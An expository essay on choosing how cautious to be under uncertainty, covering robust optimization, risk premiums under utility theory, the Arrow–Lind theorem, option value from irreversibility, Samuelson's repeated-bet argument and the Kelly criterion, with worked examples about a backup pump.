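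A steep curve is also a reason to look for another way to reduce the sensitivity. In an example from Gotoh and colleagues, the supplier takes back unsold items for 0.75 each, so the shop receives money when sales are poor. In return, the shop makes an advance payment equal to the refund the supplier expects to pay. With an order of 44 units, the contract leaves expected profit at 3.3 and lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178. They acknowledge that a real supplier would probably charge more than the expected refund.

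Their defense succeeds against the claim that any worst-case method must be overcautious, since a planner with a small enough uncertainty set acts almost the same as one who minimizes expected cost. It is less effective against the complaint that people use sets that are too large. The approximation holds only for small sets, and Gotoh and colleagues say there is no single correct size, because it depends on the decision-maker and the application.

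They also apply the method to CVaR itself, using 1,082 months of returns for 30 industry stock indices. An investor who minimizes her average loss over the worst 10% of months relies on about 108 observations, and the few most extreme have a large influence. Adding a set of distributions reduces this dependence, but the type of set matters again. When they compare two types at the same level of CVaR, each reduces its own measure of sensitivity more than the other does.

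### Choosing the size of the set

The usual approach is to pick a *coverage level*, such as 95%, and make the set large enough to contain the true data with that probability. The plan's cost then exceeds the worst case computed over the set at most 5% of the time. Gotoh and colleagues object that this choice ignores the costs in the problem, so there is no reason to expect 95% to produce a good plan.

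A test in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) shows how excessive the resulting protection can be. A planner has to choose quantities of 50 items, each with an uncertain cost, to reach a required total at the lowest cost. Kurtz and van Parys generated 5,000 observations of normally distributed costs, kept a fifth for testing, and built ellipsoidal uncertainty sets from the rest. The largest set contained 99% of the data used to build it. The best combinations of average and worst cost came from sets whose size parameter was at most about 12% of the largest set's, and above 17% both the average and the worst cost got worse. The sets that performed well were too small to contain a single observation.

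The small sets gave good protection, although the coverage guarantee did not apply to them, because there were many uncertain costs. Among 50 costs, some will nearly always be far from their estimates, so a set that contains most observations has to be very wide. For normal data, a set with 99% coverage protects a plan against a rise in total cost of about 8.7 standard deviations, but the cost of any given plan exceeds its average by more than 2.3 standard deviations only 1% of the time. Even at 12% of the size parameter, the set still protects against a rise of about three standard deviations.

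*Out-of-sample testing* avoids this problem by measuring performance directly. The planner holds back some of her data, tries several sizes, and keeps the one that performs best on the held-back data. Kurtz and van Parys warn that such tests can mislead when the data are few or biased. Gotoh and colleagues point out that if the test measures only average cost, a robust plan may not beat the nominal one, and any improvement is likely to be small. A plan that optimistically assumes favorable errors may even do best on the test while being more sensitive to errors in the model. Testing is also harder to rely on for high-stakes decisions, because the held-back data will seldom include a rare disaster.

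### Seeing what coverage costs

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *When Robustness Meets Conservativeness*, propose showing the planner what each level of coverage would cost her. Their method builds on *conformal prediction*, a way to obtain guarantees from past cases without assuming a particular distribution. For each candidate size, the analyst works out the robust plan and checks it against n past cases. She records how often the outcome fell outside the set, which they call *miscoverage*, and the regret of the plan. She then adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, B:

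estimate = (sum of the n recorded losses + B) / (n + 1)

For miscoverage, B is 1. If the outcome fell outside the set in 2 of 50 cases, the estimate is 3/51, or 5.9%, instead of 4%. Repeating this for every set size gives a curve of miscoverage against regret, which the planner can use to choose a size.

For any size she fixes in advance, the estimate is on average at least as high as the true expected loss. This requires B to be known and the past and future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The estimate from a particular sample may still be too low. For independent cases, Zhou and Zhu also give a margin that covers a single sample. For 95% confidence in a miscoverage estimate, the margin is about 25 percentage points with 50 cases and 4.6 points with 1,000.

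The method was tested on four simulated problems: a small linear program, an inventory decision, an investment portfolio and a shortest route. With only 10 past cases, it chose sizes close to the best available compromise for several weightings of miscoverage and regret. Three standard methods that aimed for 5% miscoverage had much higher regret, and did well only when the weighting ignored regret.

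The imaginary case probably contributed little to this result. It shrinks the plain averages for all sizes by the same factor, n/(n + 1), and then adds the same constant, B/(n + 1), so the size with the lowest weighted total is the same one the planner would have chosen from the plain averages. The improvement came from taking regret into account at all. The imaginary case does make the reported figures more cautious, but the guarantee covers a size fixed in advance, not one the planner picks after seeing the curve.

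The method is also hard to use where a disaster is possible. If the largest possible regret, B, is 100,000 and there are 50 past cases, the imaginary case alone adds about 1,960 to every estimate of regret. In their experiments, Zhou and Zhu set B to the largest regret they had seen in 100 simulations, which would not be safe for rare losses. The method can also require a lot of computation, because each candidate size may require solving two optimization problems per past case.

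Increasing coverage does not always increase expected regret. In their counterexample, the outcome is +1 nine times out of ten, but the smaller set contains only −1, so it misses the more likely outcome. Enlarging the set to include both values reduces miscoverage from 90% to zero and expected regret from about 3.8 to 1.0.

### Predictions without error bounds

Machine-learning models often make accurate predictions but come with no useful limit on their errors. A planner who has to cover every possible error would need an enormous uncertainty set, so Kurtz and van Parys don't fix its size. For each possible level of error, they take a plan's worst-case cost and subtract the lowest worst-case cost that any plan could achieve at that level. They call the difference *adversarial regret*. In the basic version of their method, the planner chooses the plan whose largest adversarial regret across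 all levels of error is smallest.

Suppose a model predicts a 1% chance that the pump will fail, and L is 200. The operator does not know how wrong the model is, but thinks the true chance could be anywhere from zero to some limit u. If she buys the backup, her adversarial regret is largest when the prediction is right, where it equals 8, because she has paid 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2. If she does not buy it, her adversarial regret is largest when the chance of failure is u, where it equals 200u − 10. She therefore buys when u is above 9%.

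Under the worst-case rule over the same range of probabilities, she should buy when u is above 5%. Under minimax regret, she should buy only when u is above 10%, because that rule also counts the regret of 10 she would have if the pump could not fail at all. Kurtz and van Parys consider it a fault that minimax regret takes good surprises into account. In one of their examples, a firm must place a hub to serve customers whose locations it can only predict. The location chosen by minimax regret has a higher worst-case cost, at every level of error, than the one the firm would choose if it trusted the prediction completely.

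Their guarantee requires no probabilities. For any error within the range the planner has considered, the cost of her plan will exceed the best achievable worst-case cost for that error by no more than the calculated amount. This amount may be large, in which case no single plan does well at every level of error. It can be infinite when there is no limit to how far away customers may be. The planner can then let the permitted regret grow with the error, but she has to choose how quickly it grows, and that choice again determines how conservative she is.

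They tried the method on the same 50-item problem with normally distributed costs, averaging the results over 25 versions. For most settings, it gave better combinations of average and worst cost than ordinary robust optimization or minimax regret. A rival method, *robust satisficing*, gave similar results but depended heavily on the target cost. In that method, the planner sets the target and limits how fast the cost may rise above it as errors grow. The test was easier than the situation they designed their own method for, because they took the range of possible errors from 4,000 past observations.

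### Scheduling power plants in New England

A power grid operator has to decide a day ahead which power plants to start, because many take hours to warm up, and then adjusts their output the next day to meet demand. Traditionally, operators schedule for the forecast and add a reserve. In *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, Dimitris Bertsimas, Eugene Litvinov and colleagues (2013) instead looked for the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost over an uncertainty set for demand across the grid. They used a budget of uncertainty to limit how much demand could depart from the forecast at once, and they allowed output to adjust after demand became known.

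In simulations of the New England grid, the robust schedules cost less on average than the traditional ones, and their costs varied much less. The grid's operator, ISO New England, also claims greater reliability and a "sizable savings" in a description published by ESIG, an association of power-system specialists, and says it is putting the method into practice. ISO New England's engineers helped develop the method, so its assessment is not independent.

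The traditional schedule was already conservative, since it included a reserve, so the robust model's lower average cost does not mean that caution was free. The robust model seems to have used spare capacity better by accounting for where and when shortages would be expensive. A schedule that minimized expected cost under the true distribution would do at least as well on average, but the grid operator does not know that distribution. The study therefore supports replacing a crude form of protection with a better one, but it does not settle whether the operator should pay more for protection than the losses it expects to prevent.

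Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015) improved on this kind of model in *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*. Earlier versions had two stages, as if the operator would see the whole day's demand before adjusting any plant's output. In the new model, each adjustment depends only on what the operator has seen so far. In computational tests that included a real power system with 2,736 connection points, it had lower operating costs and better reliability than both a schedule that ignored uncertainty and the existing two-stage models. At least part of this gain probably came from describing the operator's information more accurately, which a planner can do without becoming more or less cautious.

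## What makes a decision high-stakes

The argument's third premise suggests choosing a more cautious setting for any of these rules when losses do not average out. Whether a loss is of this kind depends more on how much of the bearer's wealth it takes, and on whether anyone can undo it, than on its amount. A loss of 100,000 would close a small workshop but would hardly affect an oil company.

### Losses relative to wealth

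Economists use a *utility function*, U(W), to describe the value a person places on having total wealth W. For most people, U rises less steeply as W grows, because an extra 1,000 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. A person with such a function is risk-averse about money if she maximizes expected utility. She still minimizes expected cost if she measures cost in lost utility instead of money.

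A common choice, which goes back to Bernoulli, is the logarithm, under which losing half of one's wealth does the same harm to rich and poor. Suppose a woman with 1,000,000 faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The most she should pay to remove the risk is the amount m that leaves her exactly as well off as bearing it:

ln(1,000,000 − m) = 0.99 × ln(1,000,000) + 0.01 × ln(999,000)

The solution is m = 10.005, while the expected loss is 10. The difference is the *risk premium*, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines as the most that someone would give up, on average, to be free of a risk. Here the premium is half a cent if the units are dollars, but it grows quickly with the size of the loss.

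| Loss, with a 1% chance | Expected loss | Most worth paying | Multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.005 | 1.0005 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,053 | 1.05 |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 6,908 | 1.38 |
| 900,000 | 9,000 | 22,763 | 2.53 |
| 990,000 | 9,900 | 45,007 | 4.55 |

Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and Kenneth Arrow independently, found a formula for small risks. Paying a premium π lowers utility by about πU′, where U′ is the slope of the utility function. Bearing a risk that averages zero lowers expected utility only because U is curved, since the effects of its slope cancel between gains and losses. The reduction is about half the variance of the risk times −U″, where U″ measures the curvature. Setting the two reductions equal gives

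π ≈ ½ × variance × (−U″/U′)

For logarithmic utility, −U″/U′ is 1/W. The variance grows with the square of the loss, so doubling a small loss quadruples the premium but only doubles the expected loss. A person who cares a lot about large losses can therefore nearly ignore her risk aversion when deciding about small ones.

Watt and Gunby (2021) point out in *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks* that the formula fails for large risks. For the 1% chance of losing 900,000, it gives a premium of about 4,010, but the true figure is 13,763. The formula uses the curvature at a wealth of 1,000,000, while the harm depends on what life is like with 100,000.

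That part of the utility function is also the hardest to know. Two people who agree about everyday risks can still disagree widely about catastrophic ones. Under another common choice of utility function, U = −1/W², the most it is worth paying to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is 10.015, almost the same as under logarithmic utility. For a 1% chance of losing 900,000, it is about 291,000, which is 32 times the expected loss and nearly 13 times the logarithmic figure.

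The pump shows what relative size can and cannot justify. With L at 100,000 and a failure chance of 1 in 100,000, the backup costs ten times the expected loss it prevents. An operator with logarithmic utility buys it only if a failure would leave her with less than about 5. With U = −1/W², she buys it if a failure would take more than three quarters of her wealth. If the chance were one in a billion, both would decline unless a failure took very nearly everything they had. Relative size can therefore be a good reason to pay several times the expected loss, but it isn't a reason to ignore the probability. (Logarithmic utility has no lower limit, so a total loss is infinitely bad, and that causes trouble of its own.)

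### Why small losses deserve little caution

A person with logarithmic utility and $1,000,000 in wealth would accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $101. Many people refuse even when the gain is $110. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that expected utility theory cannot explain such refusals without also predicting absurd choices about larger bets.

Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth. Gaining $110 would then add no more to her utility than losing $100 would subtract. Because each extra dollar adds less utility as she gets richer, the last dollar she might gain is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as the last dollar she might lose. Those two dollars are $210 apart, so each extra $210 of wealth reduces the value of one more dollar by at least an eleventh.

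These reductions compound. If she were 2,100 dollars richer, an extra dollar would be worth at most 39% as much to her as it is now. If she were 21,000 dollars richer, it would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much. The values of all further dollars add up to at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 dollars at their present worth to her, so no prize can be worth more than that. Each dollar she loses also matters more to her than the one before. Rabin calculated that she would refuse a 50-50 bet of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum, however large.

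One reply is that people may not refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, refuses it only if she has less than 1,100. This avoids the most extreme conclusion, but refusing the bet over a wealth range of just 21,000, well within many people's savings, still implies that an extra dollar loses almost all its value across that range.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj reject a different assumption. According to Schechter's (2006) summary in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, they hold that the difficulty arises if utility depends on total wealth and disappears if it depends on income. If a person judges each gain or loss by itself, her refusal today cannot be used to infer how she would value a dollar after becoming $21,000 richer, so Rabin's chain of reductions cannot begin. Other economists object that this gives up most of what expected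 utility was supposed to provide, because she may now respond differently to two offers that would leave her with the same wealth. Rabin suspected that the main cause was *loss aversion*, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, both measured from one's current position.

Switching to another theory of choice does not necessarily help. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, showed that arguments like Rabin's apply to a wide range of alternatives. CVaR leads to a similar absurdity. A person who minimizes her average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes refuses an even chance of losing 100 or gaining a million, because the million never enters the average.

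These results support the argument for accepting small risks. A manager who dislikes losses may pay 20 to remove a 1% chance of losing 1,000, but logarithmic utility justifies the payment only if she has less than about 1,250. For a firm with more than that, making such payments against hundreds of minor risks is just a steady expense. Cox and Sadiraj's reply explains why someone might behave this way, but it does not show that the firm benefits beyond sparing its manager some unpleasant surprises.

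### When many people share a loss

If stakes depend on how much of a person's wealth is lost, dividing a loss among more people should lower the stakes. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Arrow and Robert Lind concluded that, under certain conditions, a government should ignore risk and judge public investments by their expected return, even though private investors adjust for risk.

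This follows from the square in the Arrow–Pratt formula. When n taxpayers share a risk equally, each bears 1/n of the loss and 1/n² of the variance. Each person's risk premium is therefore 1/n² of the original, and the n premiums add up to 1/n of the original. If 1,000 taxpayers, each with 1,000,000, share the 1% chance of losing 900,000, each may have to pay 900. Their premiums total about 4, compared with 13,763 for one person bearing the whole loss. With a million taxpayers, the total is less than a cent.

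Spreading a project's risk across many people is different from owning many projects whose results average out. Arrow and Lind denied that their result depended on having many projects. They call the "risk-spreading aspect" essential in a passage quoted in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979). A government with only one project could still go by its expected return.

The theorem therefore contradicts one part of the third premise. A decision does not call for a conservative rule merely because it is made only once. If enough people share the loss, nobody loses enough for risk aversion to matter, even though gains and losses do not average out over time.

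Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list three conditions for the theorem. First, the government takes all the benefits of the project and pays all its costs, then passes on the net return through taxes. Second, the return is independent of what each person's disposable income would otherwise be. Third, each person's share shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

The first and third conditions fail when a loss falls on a few people. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of bursting, which would cost 100 households 900,000 each out of their 1,000,000. If a million taxpayers compensate them in full, protection is worth about 900,040, hardly more than the expected loss of 900,000. If nobody compensates the households, protection is worth 2,276,300 to them in total, whatever the size of the country. Arrow and Lind avoided this problem by assuming full compensation, which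 they acknowledged was unrealistic. For deaths and serious injuries, compensation can spread the financial loss but little of the harm.

The third condition also fails for *public goods*, such as clean air, which everyone enjoys in full. Adding people does not reduce the harm that air pollution does to each of them. Foldes and Rees add that the condition fails for projects that have to grow with the population, such as a national electricity grid. A grid collapse would hurt each household about as much in a country of 100 million as in one of 10 million.

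Failures of independence affect far more projects. When a taxpayer whose income already varies receives a share of a project's return, the variance of her total income changes by the variance of her share plus twice its covariance with her other income. Adding up the premiums of n similar taxpayers gives

total premium ≈ (−U″/U′) × [variance of return / 2n + covariance of return with a taxpayer's income]

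As n grows, the first term in the brackets approaches zero, but the second does not depend on n. If a project loses money in the same years that everyone's income falls, spreading the losses over more taxpayers will not remove that risk.

The covariance can also be negative, and this case matters most for protection against disasters. Suppose an epidemic has a 1% chance of halving everyone's consumption, and a store of medical supplies would provide a little extra consumption if that happened. With logarithmic utility, a unit of consumption is worth twice as much to people who have half as much. The store is therefore worth about twice its expected benefit, however many taxpayers contribute to it. When a loss would strike everyone at once, a government has a reason to pay more than the expected loss it would prevent, even though each taxpayer's share of the risk looks small.

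Foldes and Rees found that ordinary taxation makes independence harder to satisfy. An irrigation project raises farmers' incomes, the farmers pay tax on the increase, and the government may use the revenue to change tax rates or spending. Apart from some unrealistic special cases, their proof requires that the project's income be untaxed and that the government keep none of it. They concluded that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. That conclusion seems too harsh in practice, because a weak dependence produces only a small covariance. Their objection is more serious for large projects whose returns rise and fall with the whole economy.

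Baumstark and Gollier report that the theorem has nevertheless had a large influence on public spending. Governments apply it mainly through the *discount rate*, the annual percentage by which they reduce the value of future benefits. Gollier (2025) reports in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta* that most governments use the same rate whatever the project's risk. They therefore give no extra credit to earthquake-resistant buildings or reserve hospital capacity, which are most useful when people are worse off, and apply no penalty to new transport links that bring benefits mainly in good times.

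According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires a discount rate adjusted to each project's risk. Its analysts start from 1.2% and add 2% times the project's *beta*, the percentage change in its net benefit when national consumption changes by 1%. A benefit of 100 due in ten years is then worth about 89 today if it is independent of consumption, and about 73 if it rises and falls in proportion to consumption. Norway made similar adjustments until a 2012 report recommended a single rate, partly because analysts had enough discretion over risk estimates to favor interested parties. In Gollier's model, using a single rate reduces welfare as much as a permanent 15% to 45% cut in consumption would. The model includes rare economic catastrophes and assumes that everyone invests by the wrong rule, so these figures are not estimates of the gain from reforming government budgets alone.

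### Losses that nobody can undo

Some decisions are high-stakes because they are irreversible. Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher found in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that the chance to learn more gives a decision-maker a reason to avoid commitments she cannot reverse, even if she is not risk-averse. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

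Suppose a town can drain a marsh to make farmland but cannot restore the marsh afterward. The farmland would be worth 10 in each of two periods. The marsh is worth 8 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 16 if it turns out to protect the town from floods and 2 if it does not. The two outcomes are equally likely.

Draining now brings 20. Never draining brings 8 plus an average of 9, or 17. If these were the only options, the town should drain. But it can also wait one period, learn what the marsh is worth, and then decide. Half the time it keeps a marsh worth 16, and half the time it drains and gets 10, so waiting brings 8 + 13 = 21.

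Waiting costs the town 2 because the marsh is worth less than farmland in the first period. In return, the town gets a one-in-two chance of avoiding a mistake that would cost 6, which is worth 3 on average. Economists call this 3 the *option value*, or quasi-option value, of keeping the marsh. Ben Bernanke stated the general test in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980): an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

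All of this is ordinary expected value, calculated with a complete list of options. Looking only at the worst outcome doesn't help a decision-maker account for irreversibility, and here the worst-case rule leads to the opposite choice. Draining now guarantees 20, while waiting brings only 18 if the marsh turns out to be worth 2, so a town that follows the rule destroys the marsh at once. Minimax regret favors waiting, because its greatest regret is 2, compared with 4 for draining.

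Multiplying every figure by a thousand would not change the town's choice either. But if the town could restore the marsh at no cost, it would drain immediately and collect an average of 23 over the two periods.

The case for waiting depends on what happens afterwards.

| After the town waits | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| It learns the marsh's value and can still drain it | 21 | wait |
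| It learns nothing new | 18 | drain now |
| It learns the value but can no longer drain | 17 | drain now |

In the second row, the town gives up 2 and then faces the same choice with the same knowledge. Imperfect information may not justify waiting either. If the town commissions a survey that is equally likely to be right whichever value is true, waiting is worthwhile only if that likelihood is above 6/7, or about 86%. Information is also worthless if it could not change the decision, for example if the marsh could never be worth more than 10.

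The third row covers cases where delay is also irreversible. The farmers might take their money elsewhere, leaving the town stuck with the marsh. If the chance of this is more than one in four, the town should drain the marsh now. A patient deciding whether to have a tumor removed may be in the same position, since a surgeon cannot reverse the operation and the tumor may spread while she waits. Advice to "keep options open" doesn't help her until she knows which options each choice would close, how likely that is, and what she would lose.

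The marsh example is also simpler than many real decisions because the town drains either all of the marsh or none of it. When a decision-maker can choose how far to commit, expecting better information does not always lead her to commit less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that she will commit less if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, and that this condition holds more often than economists had recognized. The effect can fail when people strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, people who expected to learn more before a later investment chose more flexible portfolios beforehand, as predicted.

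For the operator with one pump, option value may favor buying the backup now. She can then run the main pump safely, learn how reliable it is, and later sell the backup for part of its price. If she waits for evidence before buying, the pump may fail in the meantime, and she cannot recover that loss. Waiting would be sensible if she could test the pump before the plant came to depend on it.

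## One decision or many: when risks average out

The case for accepting risk to lower expected cost depends mainly on the premise that small, recoverable losses average out over many decisions.

### A thousand pumps

Suppose a company runs 1,000 pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing and a loss of 200 if it does. Backups for all of them cost 10,000. Without backups, the company can expect ten failures, at a cost of 2,000. About 96% of the time, between 4 and 16 pumps will fail, costing between 800 and 3,200. Going without backups would cost more than buying them only if more than 50 pumps failed, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion billion.

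This follows from the *law of large numbers*. As the number of independent, similar and bounded risks grows, the probability that the average cost per decision is within any given margin of the expected cost approaches 1. If the cost of one decision has a standard deviation of σ, the total over n decisions has a standard deviation of σ√n, because the variances of independent costs add. The average therefore has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For one pump, σ is about 20.

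| Pumps | Cost of always buying | Average cost of never buying | Standard deviation of that cost | Chance that never buying costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 1% |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 63 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 199 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 629 | less than 1 in 10¹⁸ |

The chance in the last column rises before it falls. It is 17% with 19 pumps, because a single failure costs more than all 19 backups. A few repetitions can therefore make the policy that is cheaper on average more likely to end up costing more. As pumps are added, the total cost also becomes less predictable in absolute terms, and only the cost per pump becomes more predictable.

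### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A hundred bets win $5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $1,500. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of losing any money overall at 1 in 2,300 and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that "no sane person" would turn down the hundred bets.

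Samuelson replied that the colleague was inconsistent if he maximized expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Refusing at wealth w means that

½U(w + 200) + ½U(w − 100) < U(w)

Let Wₖ be his wealth after k bets. The inequality holds for every value that W₉₉ can take, so it also holds on average:

expected U(W₁₀₀) < expected U(W₉₉)

By the same reasoning, 98 bets are better than 99, and so on down to none. A series of bets therefore cannot raise expected utility if each bet lowers it.

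The proof is sound, but it depends on a very demanding condition, that the colleague would refuse the bet at every wealth from $9,900 below his present level to $19,800 above it. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse it only if she had less than $200. Thoma (2019) calculates in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that if the colleague did refuse throughout that range, then by the time he was $2,000 richer, another dollar would be worth at most 0.2% as much to him as one of the last hundred he now has. Rabin found the same kind of collapse in the value of an extra dollar.

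Samuelson himself warned in a footnote that someone who would accept the single bet when richer might reasonably accept a long series. The economist Stephen Ross later proved a general result of this kind. According to Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, a person will accept a long enough series of favorable, independent bets unless her utility falls at least exponentially fast as her losses grow. Zhao's example of someone whose utility falls that fast is a person who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10.

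Stefánsson instead questions the step from "he would refuse the last bet, whatever happened before" to "he should prefer 99 bets to 100". This step relies on the principle that if one option is better given each of several events, and one of those events must occur, it is better overall. Stefánsson offers a draw from 100 tickets as a counterexample. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, and the other tickets pay nothing. Someone who knows the drawn ticket is among the first 34 may prefer the certain $2,400. If it is among the others, the options are equal. Yet before she knows which group the ticket is in, she may prefer A, since a 33% chance of $3,500 looks better than a 34% chance of $2,400. Anyone who considers these preferences rational has no reason to accept Samuelson's step.

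Samuelson thought that his colleague had asked for the wrong thing. He should have asked to split the bet into a hundred smaller ones.

| Offer | Average gain | Standard deviation | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, win $200 or lose $100 | $50 | $150 | −$100 |
| A hundred such bets | $5,000 | $1,500 | −$10,000 |
| A hundred bets, win $2 or lose $1 | $50 | $15 | −$100 |

The same distinction applies to insurance. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles the most it can lose. If it also doubles the number of owners, the most each owner can lose stays the same and a loss becomes less likely. Arrow and Lind's result about taxpayers also rests on dividing a risk among more people.

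### Judging choices as a policy

People make hundreds of risky choices over the years, though rarely all at once. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people tend to treat each choice as unique and become too cautious because they overlook how much pooling reduces relative risk. For example, a household might buy a two-year warranty on a laptop, while a firm buying a hundred laptops would probably pay for repairs itself. But the household will also buy phones, washing machines and more laptops, so it too could decline warranties and pay for repairs.

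Kahneman and Lovallo also found that people who look at each project in isolation forecast too optimistically, because they rely on the plan and neglect how similar projects turned out. This optimism partly offsets their excessive timidity about risk, so a manager who becomes less timid but keeps making overly optimistic forecasts may accept many unfavorable bets.

Philosophers disagree about whether the long run should influence a single choice. Thoma examines a theory by Lara Buchak that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the version Thoma uses, a gamble is worth the average result of the worse of two independent tries. Samuelson's bet is then worth −$25. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth about $4,155. (Thoma gives $4,005 for the last figure, which does not match the formula.) Someone who values gambles this way refuses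 one or two bets but accepts three together, so her decision depends on how many choices she considers at once.

If she takes each choice separately, she refuses a hundred times and misses an almost certain gain. She would even pay a large sum at the start to commit herself to accepting. If she makes a plan for the whole series and follows it, she accepts every bet, as someone who maximized expected gain would. Thoma concludes that for small stakes such theories offer no real alternative to maximizing expected gain. The argument is weaker for a person who doubts that she should follow a plan once she no longer likes its next step. However, Thoma points out that people seldom know which choice of a given kind will be their last, so they can't use the backward reasoning that leads to refusing every bet.

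Zhao makes a similar case about decisions that affect other people. A health official can save 400 of 1,000 patients for certain, or take an even chance of saving all of them or none. Many would choose to save the 400. If officials face a hundred independent decisions like this one, always taking the risk saves 50,000 people on average, while always choosing the safe option saves 40,000. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer people than the safe one is about 1.8%. (Zhao's figure of 2.8% includes ties.) Nearly everyone would want all the officials to follow the risky policy, and Zhao argues that no official has grounds to exempt herself. An official who will face only one such decision may reply that she cannot control what the others do. Zhao objects on moral grounds that the official would be breaking a rule she wants everyone else to follow.

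Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, objects that the law of large numbers describes what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, while people make a finite number. In one example, a donation cures one person of blindness for certain, or gives a 1% chance of curing 101. The risky option is better on average, but only by 0.01 of a person. With utility equal to the square root of the number cured, a donor needs more than 2,540 such decisions before she prefers always taking the risk. With logarithmic utility she needs about 5,060. Under the version of Buchak's theory above, she needs more than 300,000. (Wilkinson gives 11, which cannot be right, since 11 risky donations would cure nobody about 90% of the time.)

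A rough formula shows how many decisions are enough. If the option with the lower expected cost saves d per decision on average, and the saving has a standard deviation of σ, then n decisions save nd with a standard deviation of σ√n. The total saving is about 98% certain to be positive when nd is twice σ√n, which gives

n = (2σ/d)²

For the pump, d is 8 and σ is about 20, so about 25 pumps are enough. For the donor, d is 0.01 and σ is about 10, so she needs about four million decisions. The average is a reliable guide within one lifetime only if the advantage is reasonably large compared with the risk.

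Risks can average out across decisions that differ, as long as no single decision dominates. Suppose the company with 1,000 pumps also has one whose failure would cost 100,000, as much as 500 ordinary failures. Savings on the other pumps could not offset that loss. Zhao accepts that the argument does not cover a decision whose stakes exceed those of all the others combined. Wilkinson, defending risk aversion, considers this exception decisive, because decisions with exceptional stakes, such as whether to start a war, are the ones people most need to get right. The exception also helps the case for reserving caution for such decisions, because the long-run argument supports using expected cost for routine decisions and stops applying at roughly the point where the case calls for caution.

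### Losses that arrive together

A hundred bets settled by a single toss are one large bet. As Zhao notes, Samuelson's colleague would then win $20,000 or lose $10,000, and he would have no more reason to accept than before.

Most related risks are linked more loosely. Suppose that in 19 years out of 20 each of the company's pumps has a 0.5% chance of failing, but that in the other year extreme heat raises the chance to 10.5%. The chance of failure still averages 1%, so never buying backups still costs 2,000 a year on average. But the cost is about 1,000 in an ordinary year and about 21,000 in a hot one, which is more than twice the price of the backups. The standard deviation of the yearly cost rises from about 630 to about 4,400.

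If any two pumps' costs have a correlation of ρ, the average cost per pump has a standard deviation of

σ√[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

As n grows, the first term approaches zero, but the second approaches ρ. In the example, ρ is about 0.05, yet 1,000 pumps average out no better than about 20 independent ones would. Adding another 10,000 would make almost no difference.

Correlation does not change the expected cost, so a company that can pay 21,000 in a bad year should still go without backups. Over several decades the hot years will average out too, provided they are independent. A company that can't pay has a reason for caution that it would miss if it examined each pump separately. It may also have a cheaper remedy than 1,000 backups, such as cooling some of the pumps or buying from makers whose pumps have different weaknesses.

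### Losses that multiply

In the cases so far, gains and losses add. When each stake is a share of current wealth, they multiply, and maximizing expected wealth can ruin almost everyone who does it.

If a gambler faces Samuelson's odds again but stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Her expected wealth grows by a fraction f/2 per bet, so she maximizes it by staking everything every time. After ten such bets, her expected wealth is about 58 times what she started with. But that average comes entirely from the one gambler in 1,024 who wins all ten bets and ends with 59,049 times her starting wealth, while the rest end with nothing.

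The law of large numbers still applies here, but to the logarithm of wealth, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Over many bets, the growth of the logarithm per bet approaches

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

The *Kelly criterion* is the rule of choosing the stake that maximizes this growth rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + 2f) = 1/(2 − 2f), so f = ¼.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth in expected wealth per bet | Typical growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets, starting from 100 |
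|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3.9% | 4,690 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 36,100 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 100 |
| 75% | 37.5% | −21% | almost nothing |
| 100% | 50% | ruin | 0 |

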